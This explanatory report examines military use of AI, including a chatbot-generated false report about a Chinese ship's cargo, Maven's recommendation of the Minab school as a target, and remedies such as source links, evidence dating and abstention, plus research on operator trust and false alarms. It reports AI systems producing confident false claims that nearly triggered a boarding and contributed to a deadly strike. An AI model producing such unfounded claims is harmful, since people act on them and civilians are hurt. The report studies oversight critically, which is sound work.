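Engineers can raise the threshold of a missile-warning sensor, and testers can measure its false alarm rate on harmless objects. An analyst using a chatbot usually has no threshold to adjust. They can tell the chatbot to be cautious, but they can't know how much more evidence it will then require before calling a cargo suspicious. The chatbot also seldom gives a probability for each claim. The analyst can ask for one, but someone would have to check whether those probabilities are calibrated, as with any other displayed probability.

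Testers could measure a false alarm rate for a narrow task by keeping the model, the instructions and the question the same and running the model on several hundred ships' manifests whose true contents they knew. The rate would apply only to that combination, so a new version of the model would need a new test. Analysts ask chatbots so many different questions that most will never have been tested this way.

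As with other rare threats, most accusations will probably be false if very few of the ships analysts check carry parts for nuclear weapons. But analysts don't choose ships at random, so the share of true accusations also depends on how good their reasons were for suspecting each ship.

Long reports also contain more opportunities for error. If a report makes 20 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, about a third of such reports will contain at least one mistake. In practice the mistakes probably cluster. A model that has misidentified the cargo may then describe its purpose and its likely buyer. These details will fit together because they all follow from the same error, and a reader can easily mistake their consistency for corroboration.

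Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes two studies of how people respond to AI-generated text. In January 2026, researchers at Wharton found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied even on results they knew were wrong. A Princeton paper in February found that a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Both findings concern chatbot users in general, and trained analysts may be more careful.

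### The Chinese ship

The false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 began when a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Lillis and Cohen published the story on 18 September. According to Schuler, two of their four unnamed sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions.

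Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's account does not specify exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials discovered the error. Retellings also assign blame differently. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, whereas Schuler attributes it to the chatbot. Both could be right, since the analyst adopted the chatbot's conclusion.

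The missing details affect which remedy would have worked. If the chatbot invented a link between the manifest and a weapons programme, the analyst could have found the error by opening the original documents. If the intercepted signals were themselves misleading, the originals would have supported the false report. If the analyst assumed in the question that the cargo was suspicious, better training in how to word questions might have helped most.

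The analyst used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format, which probably made the error harder to notice. Officers who receive a report in that format expect somebody to have weighed the evidence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident" while seeing less of the data's origin. CNN also found that military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

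### The school in Minab

Old data can also cause a false identification. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more.

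The UN mission concluded that the United States had fired two cruise missiles at the school, and found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had also reached a preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible. The US military has not formally accepted that conclusion, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

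The building once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times found from satellite data that the two were fenced off from each other sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of how news of the change failed to reach commanders. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years late.

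#### What people dispute about Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other data so that staff can plan strikes in one program. It can also suggest and rank targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the analysts who had built the target lists. They thought the base had probably been on such a list long before the war, and said AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have turned up the school.

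Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven, according to EconoTimes' summary of its investigation. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

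In both accounts, the wrong label came from people and was there before Maven used it, but the accounts differ on how much Maven's recommendation mattered. To settle that, investigators would have to establish whether planners would have struck the site on the first day anyway, and whether anyone skipped a check because Maven had recommended the site. The role of Anthropic's Claude, which runs inside Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents.

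David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Nobody seriously disputes that, but it doesn't show whether that person had any reason to doubt the label. The target vetting that checks the underlying intelligence is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed its review of the intelligence. By late October the Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

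#### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Keating says this reassessment happens before the system makes a recommendation. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

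Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a school and somebody removes the school from that day's list, the wrong label will stay in the record until a person changes it. The new check also needs access to evidence that contradicts the label, which in this case was stored in a separate tool.

The published accounts don't give the number of wrong labels Maven has found or how many of its flags were false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have the wrong label, and the check flags nine of them along with 5% of the correctly labeled targets. Reviewers would receive about 59 flags, about 50 of them false, and one civilian building would stay on the list unflagged. The check would still be very useful, provided that reviewers don't start dismissing its flags because most are false.

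### Ways to catch a false report

#### Linking each claim to its source

A tool can link every sentence in its output to the passage the sentence is based on, so that the analyst can open the original. In the ship case, the sentence about nuclear components would have led to a line of the manifest or an intercepted message. If the passage mentioned only industrial pumps, for example, the analyst would have seen that the model had added the nuclear connection. Some sound conclusions combine several documents. The tool should mark these as inferences and link to all the documents.

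The links can be wrong. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Newer tools probably do better, and citing a document already in the system should be easier than finding one on the web. Software can check that a cited document exists and contains the quoted words, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim. There is no public measurement of how many false intelligence reports this would stop.

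#### Dating the evidence

A system that warns when a claim rests on old data has to measure the claim's age from when somebody last observed what it asserts. For the Minab entry, that means the last time somebody observed the building in military use. The label described the site as it was before the fence went up, the imagery was reportedly seven years old, and people had reviewed the building more than once since. A check that used only the date of the latest review might have passed the entry.

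AI summaries can make outdated information harder to spot by putting today's date on a paragraph drawn from ten-year-old records. Each claim should show the date of the oldest evidence it depends on.

A fixed age limit would work poorly because the location of a mobile launcher may be out of date within an hour, while a runway stays in place for decades. The Decoder notes that some target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, so a strict limit could produce hundreds of warnings about entries that were still correct. Combining age with a sign of change would be more useful. Satellite images of the Minab school, for example, showed a new wall and a separate entrance. The Pentagon has not published any measured effect of its new refresh procedures.

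#### Finding a second source with a different origin

A second source helps only if it could have been right when the first was wrong, which is why two sensors misled by the same object can't confirm each other. The formatted report was based on the chatbot's answer about the ship, so the two were one source. If the analyst had given another chatbot the same intercepts, its agreement would have shown only that both models produced the same interpretation.

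Port records or a photograph of the loading might have provided a separate check for the ship. Albergotti reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare planned targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. The referral is important because an enemy could protect a barracks by listing it as a school if the software removed such sites automatically.

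This kind of check should substantially reduce errors when the sources are independent. Its benefit for AI-written intelligence is inferred from the general argument, and no published trial has compared reports with and without the check.

#### Declining to answer

A model that declines to answer when its evidence is weak has something like a threshold, and the best setting again depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

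Here there are some figures. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| **GPT-5-thinking-mini** | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The second model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the first, and its share of right answers was only two percentage points lower. Ranked by right answers alone, the first model would have come out ahead. The models differ in other ways, so declining to answer may not account for the whole improvement. A trivia question is also much simpler than a judgement about a ship's cargo, and both models are more than a year old.

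Declining to answer can lead analysts to miss a real threat. If the ship had been carrying weapons parts, a reply of "insufficient evidence" could have ended the inquiry. The tool should therefore state what evidence is missing so that the analyst can look for it. It should also record the refusal, because an analyst under pressure may reword the question until the model answers.

#### Marking AI-written text

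If AI-written text were marked, later readers could see how a report came about. In the ship case, the mark would have had to survive the second use of AI, which put the findings into the standard format, and every later copy or summary. A line at the top of the document could easily be lost in those steps, so marking each paragraph would be safer.

If analysts use AI for nearly everything, however, nearly every paragraph will carry the mark and readers will stop noticing it. Marking what nobody has checked, and naming the person who verified the rest, would then be more helpful. The Wharton finding is another reason for modest expectations, because a label may not deter people who rely on an answer they know to be wrong. No one has measured how marking affects decisions further up a military chain of command.

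### Benefits and the time available for checking

These checks take time, and the armed forces adopted the tools largely to save it. The most direct claim of a benefit comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, in a statement to a Senate committee on 12 May (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). He said that from the first day of the war, a small team had used AI to convert top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a lower classification and send it to aircraft and drone crews. By his account, the tool took two or three seconds to do what had taken people 20 to 30 minutes.

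Conley said his command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. He gave no number, and it is hard to know which aircraft Iran would otherwise have shot down. But the tool could plausibly have saved aircraft, because a drone flying at 300 kilometres per hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in the time the old process took, enough to bring it within range of a missile battery that somebody already knew about. The tool also seems to have passed on existing intelligence, which leaves less room for invention than asking a chatbot what a ship is carrying.

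The record on targeting is less encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the system had reduced it. This doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, since other things about the campaign may also have changed.

How much checking is reasonable depends on how long the decision can wait and on what happens if the report is false:

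| Decision | Time available | Harm if the report is false | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warn a drone crew about a missile battery** | Seconds or minutes | A detour | Send the warning, then check it |
| **Intercept a cargo ship** | Probably hours | A boarding that could start a conflict | Read the original intelligence before aircraft take off |
| **Strike a building on a prepared list** | Months or years | Civilian deaths | New imagery, public records and a second analyst |

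A cargo ship at 15 knots travels less than 30 kilometres in an hour, so officials could usually have spent an hour on the manifest without letting the ship escape. They eventually read the underlying intelligence, and could have done so earlier with very little downside.

Targeting involves far larger numbers. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a careful check took 20 minutes per target, checking them all would take about 114 hours a day, the work of 14 or 15 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Checking the first day's thousand targets would have taken about 42 analysts. If a system like the one in the earlier example had flagged 59 doubtful cases, three analysts could have reviewed them in one shift.

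A large military could manage these numbers, but it may not have the people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades. Bloomberg linked the absence of civilian-harm specialists at Minab partly to staff cuts.

*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Cooper as saying that AI reduces work that took hours or days to seconds, and that a human always makes the final decision. The article put American strikes at 5,500 in the first 11 days. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has only a few seconds to decide. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel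 often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system, although it made errors as much as 10% of the time.

Commanders could use some of the time AI saves to check its results. If a target list that once took hours now takes minutes, an extra hour of review may still leave the process faster than before. This is harder for targets that move, because a launcher may drive away during the review. The building in Minab, however, was fixed, and it had been separate from the base for at least nine years when the war began.

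## How operators' trust changes when false alarms fall

People will spend an extra hour checking only if they think the system might be wrong. False alarms give them reason to think so, and they often trust a system more when it raises fewer. But trust can stay low long after a system has improved, and it can also become too high.

### Measuring trust, compliance and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to ask people about it. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put a five-point trust scale on a tablet in an F-16 simulator. Participants could change their rating at any time, and the scale blinked after 45 seconds to remind them. They also filled in a longer questionnaire after each mission. The two measures correlated only moderately (0.59).

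Compliance and reliance are behaviours, which researchers can observe:

| | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| **Stated trust** | Ratings during the task, or a questionnaire afterwards |
| **Compliance** | How often and how quickly people act on an alarm |
| **Reliance** | How rarely people check while the system is silent, and how well they do their other work |

A raw response rate can mislead, because some people respond to nearly everything with or without an alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore compared each student's threshold for calling an image a threat (the c of signal detection theory) with and without a cue:

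- compliance = c without a cue − c after a "threat" cue
- reliance = c after a "no threat" cue − c without a cue

Suppose that without cues someone says "threat" for 84% of the threats and 16% of the harmless images, which gives a c of 0. After a red cue, they say it for 93% of the threats and 31% of the harmless images. Their c falls to −0.5, so their compliance is 0.5. If a green cue doesn't change their answers, their reliance is 0.

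People's stated trust in a system can differ from how they use it. Scielzo and Lin found that how often participants followed the system's recommendations correlated with the questionnaire scores (0.48) but had no significant relationship with the live trust ratings. An evaluator who only asks a crew whether they trust an upgraded system will learn fairly little about how they will use it.

### When more trust is an improvement

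With a stricter threshold, the combat system in the earlier example raised fewer false alarms but missed more hostile contacts. After such a change, the crew should trust alarms more, but be less confident that no alarm means no threat. If they trust the whole system more, they will stop looking for threats when it is missing more of them. With the more sensitive detector, the crew should trust alarms more by the same amount, and can rely on the absence of an alarm as much as before.

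A single question about trust can't separate these cases. It would be more useful to ask operators what share of alarms they think are true and how many threats they think the system misses, then compare their answers with the records. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, found that people often thought an aid was less reliable than it was, and that false alarms reduced trust more than misses did.

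### F-16 pilots with a missile-warning sensor

*Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 1998) reports the experiment closest to the problem of missile warnings. US Air Force F-16 pilots flew combat and non-combat missions in a high-fidelity simulator. The missile-warning sensor had two levels of automation, and the researchers tested it at three false alarm rates. The Air Force's Common Missile Warning System office funded the study.

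As the false alarm rate rose, pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. Even those who expressed little trust preferred some automation to switching the sensor off, which can be reasonable even for a pilot who thinks the sensor is usually wrong. Cafarelli and Hansman attributed this preference to the balance of benefits and drawbacks, and to how difficult and dangerous the task was.

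When the sensor gave more false alarms, pilots also reacted more slowly to its alerts, and more missiles hit the aircraft. Pilots in these scenarios survived more often with the higher level of automation, so they may have given up some protection by choosing less automation when they lost trust. Their trust was too low, since even a sensor with many false alarms could be worth using at its higher setting.

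The increase in reaction time seemed to level off as false alarms became more common. If the same holds in reverse, the first improvement to a very poor sensor will shorten reaction times only slightly, and later improvements will bring most of the benefit. This is uncertain, though, because a comparison of three false-alarm rates doesn't show how pilots behave when they remember how bad the old version was.

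### Why other experiments give mixed results

In a 2023 experiment on mine hunting, the false alarm rate made no difference to trust in the aid. Fifty students examined 340 sonar images of the seabed, giving a first impression of each before seeing advice from an automated aid and a programmed teammate presented as human. For half of the students, the aid gave false alarms on 25% of the images and missed mines on 5.6%. For the other half, the researchers reversed these figures. Trust in the aid fell by similar amounts in both groups.

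Both aids were wrong equally often, so the one with fewer false alarms missed more mines. The experiment therefore resembles changing a detector's threshold more than improving the detector, and it doesn't show that a real improvement would leave trust unchanged. The students also got no feedback during the main task, so many may have mistaken false alarms for mines. The researchers had told them beforehand that the aid looked for objects with mine-like features, which may have made its false alarms seem excusable.

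The low-false-alarm group became more confident in their own ability, and they trusted the human teammate more, although that difference was only just significant. They may have noticed mines that the aid missed and credited themselves and the teammate. If so, a questionnaire about the aid alone would measure only part of the effect.

#### Trust as the link between errors and behaviour

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested whether false alarms change behaviour by changing trust. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while using a signalling system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The system's errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. Half the participants worked under high risk and half under low risk.

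False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance. Meyer's model predicts this, but in the tracking experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. False alarms were much more frequent in that experiment, which may partly explain the difference.

Changes in trust statistically accounted for the link between false alarms and compliance, but not for the link between misses and reliance. This is plausible because an alarm forces people to decide whether to believe it, while silence presents no obvious choice. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, divided trust into beliefs about how well the system performs, how it works and what it is for. These beliefs helped to explain behaviour only in the high-risk group, where beliefs about performance came first in the sequence.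 A crew in danger may therefore care more than a student in a safe laboratory about whether a system is trustworthy. However, the researchers varied the errors but only measured trust, so the analysis can't prove that trust caused the behaviour.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, measured thresholds, response times and stated confidence. Reliance, as measured by thresholds and response times, again depended on how often the alarms were true, but stated confidence showed no such effect. People seem to have judged alarms and silence separately when asked, but to have let their doubts about the alarms affect how they acted when there was no alarm.

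In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder reports that when an AI adviser for risky bets became more reliable, people relied more on its recommendations not to act, but their compliance with its recommendations to act did not change. The task's rewards encouraged risk-taking, so people may have needed little persuading to bet.

#### When people answer every alarm

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, found in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* that people could seem almost indifferent to how good their alarm was. Sixty students used a mouse to keep a drill on a moving box, earning 3 minerals for each second it stayed there. They could also earn 100 minerals by sending off a full cart, but they lost 50 if they sent it too early. The cart was in a hidden window, and a tone sounded when it was probably full.

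Four versions of the alarm had the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.32, but different thresholds. The most lenient detected 91% of the full carts with a 15% false alarm rate, and the strictest detected 67% with a 3% false alarm rate. Students in all four groups answered about 97% of the alarms on average. The groups also checked the cart about equally often when there was no alarm, regardless of the share of full carts the system missed. In effect, groups with more alarms checked more often in response to them simply because they had more alarms to answer.

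The rewards explain most of this. If a look at the cart took two seconds, it meant giving up 6 minerals for a chance at 100, so looking was worthwhile whenever the cart had more than a 6% chance of being full. Zuniga and colleagues also point to the small penalty for mistakes. A 97% response rate in such a task is a poor measure of trust, and the same could be true for a crew ordered to answer every alarm.

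Workload can also change operators' trust, even when the alarms stay the same. In an experiment by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 126 people chose the safest route for a military convoy using conflicting advice from an automated tool and a human. As their workload rose, their trust in the automation fell. If an armed force measures trust on a busy deployment before an upgrade and on a quiet one afterwards, it could easily mistake the effect of the lighter workload for an effect of the upgrade.

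### One unreliable drone among several

When an operator works with many sensors or drones, one unreliable unit could reduce trust in all of them. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes a test of the effect by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each flew six simulated missions, watching four drones for errors and choosing one to strike a ground target. In four missions, one drone was unreliable.

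The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly, but the unreliable drone added to their workload. Giving the drones different names and capabilities made no detectable difference. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in trust in the other drones, and Lyons warned against relying on one small study. The experiment also involved separate aircraft whose behaviour the pilots could watch. If several warnings reach a crew through the same tone or display, the crew may find it much harder to tell which sensor is at fault.

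### Whether trust recovers, and how quickly

The most direct evidence on how trust recovers comes from a simple laboratory task. Ninety-eight people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with help from an automated aid, and rated their trust in it after every ten images. For one group, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, increasing by 10 percentage points every 50 images, while for the other it fell from 100% to 50%.

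Trust fell in both groups. People who had started with the 50% aid kept losing trust while it improved, and their trust still hadn't recovered after 50 images of perfect advice. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Their trust rose over the first 200 images, as the aid became perfect, and then levelled off.

This suggests that a bad start can do lasting harm, but the task was extremely difficult and people had little chance of noticing the improvement. The colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49, people saw each image for 1.2 seconds, and nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right. In the first 50 images, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the other group trusted the 50% aid. Trust followed reliability more closely among people who were more confident in their own judgement, perhaps because they felt better able to tell when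 the aid was wrong.

The performance results were more encouraging. The group with the improving aid became more accurate as the aid improved, so they were presumably following its advice at least some of the time, regardless of how much they said they trusted it. Operators may likewise start using an upgraded system well before they say they trust it.

Recovery can be faster when people are told after each decision whether it was right. The 28 participants in Scielzo and Lin's experiment, half of them military pilots, flew four missions in which they used drones to find and destroy air defences. A confidence score helped them tell real targets from decoys among five contacts, and a report after each decision showed whether it had been right. Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in those that began with bad advice. Bad advice in one mission did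 not noticeably reduce trust in the next, although each mission lasted at most 15 minutes.

Within a mission, early experience seemed to matter most. When the first three recommendations were wrong and the last two right, trust was not significantly higher than when all were wrong. This is partly because trust was averaged over the whole mission, so a late improvement had little time to affect the average. The paper's table and text also list different sequences of good and bad advice for two of the missions, so the details are less certain than the overall difference.

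None of this shows how long a real crew would take to regain trust. The 200 images took one sitting, but if a helicopter crew hears one missile warning per flight, 200 warnings take 200 flights. If an upgrade cuts that to one warning every ten flights, they take 2,000. The crew will probably notice within weeks that there are fewer alarms. They will learn much more slowly whether they can trust the remaining ones, because the upgrade also removes most of their chances to find out.

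### When rare errors pass unnoticed

People check a system less once they trust it. Researchers call this complacency when the checking falls below what the situation requires. Suppose the combat system's false alarms fall from 500 to 50. If the crew wrongly accepted 1% of the original 500, they made 5 mistakes. If they come to accept more than 10% of the remaining 50, they will make more mistakes than before.

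Something similar happened in the chemical-plant experiment, where people checked less when more of the alarms were true. Given the detector's error rates, the group with 70% true alarms made about 11 wrong responses to alarms per 100 containers. The group with 10% true alarms made about 1, even though it had twice as many false alarms.

*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes an early flight-simulation study with an even higher error rate. Student volunteers made errors about 65% of the time when researchers had a computer prompt them to do the wrong thing. Their instruments contradicted the prompt, so they could have caught the mistake. Trained pilots would presumably check their instruments more often, but they have also had more years of correct prompts, which may make them more likely to trust a wrong one.

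In the colour experiment, when a perfect aid started to fail, people's accuracy declined along with the aid's, but their trust fell only after a delay. They had no feedback and the task was nearly impossible, so following the aid was not necessarily careless. An operator whose missile-warning sensor develops a fault may be in much the same position until someone tells them about the fault.

Lyell and Coiera concluded in a 2016 review that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This isn't a reason for designers to keep some false alarms to hold people's attention, because each one would cause the problems described earlier, and a crew can practise on errors in a simulator instead.

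### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

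On the easier images, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and the gap remained. They suggest that military education and training with AI may be responsible, but they had no cadets without that training to compare. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. The experiment tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether cadets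 would overlook a threat the AI had failed to flag, which is the greater worry when a system rarely gives alerts.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. The trials counted probably include many where the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change, because the number reported is close to the total for all easier images with AI advice. Their interpretation of the 45% as a sign of aversion to algorithms therefore looks doubtful.

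### Training, reliability figures and notice of updates

#### Practising with errors

Training that includes system errors gives operators practice with failures that a good system rarely produces. In a simulator, an instructor could run twenty correct warnings, then a false one that the crew can recognise from other data, then a missile that the sensor fails to detect. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no such practice with false alarms. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective design measures against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Practising that check is more likely to help than a lecture on the dangers of trusting machines.

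Results from the people who started with the 50% aid suggest that too many errors could have the opposite effect. Instructors should first let trainees see how the system normally performs, and tell them that the exercise contains more errors than they will see in service.

#### Telling operators the true reliability

Telling operators the system's error rates can help them calibrate their trust faster. Overall accuracy is misleading when threats are rare, so a crew needs to know what share of alarms in its area are true and what share of threats the system misses.

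The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public. It was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets' extra trust in the "tested" adviser did not help them. Reliability figures help only if somebody keeps them accurate, and they don't replace a display of confidence in the current alarm, like the one that helped pilots using the icing aid.

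Explanations carry a similar risk. Telling the mine-hunting students how their aid worked may have led them to keep trusting it despite errors that should have lowered their trust.

#### Announcing an update

Operators who learned to ignore the old version need to know that the system has changed. The researchers in the colour experiment told participants that the aid's accuracy might vary between locations, but never that it had improved, and the group that began with the 50% aid did not regain trust. A specific announcement might have worked better, though nobody tested one. Scielzo and Lin's participants started fresh with each mission, which is some reason to think a clear break helps.

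Because a version with fewer false alarms may also miss more threats, the notice should give the rates of false alarms and missed threats before and after the update, and list any threats that engineers have removed from its detection list. A demonstration would make the claim easier to believe. For example, instructors could replay a mix of recordings that used to set off false alarms and recordings of real missiles, so the crew can see which ones trigger an alarm in the new version.
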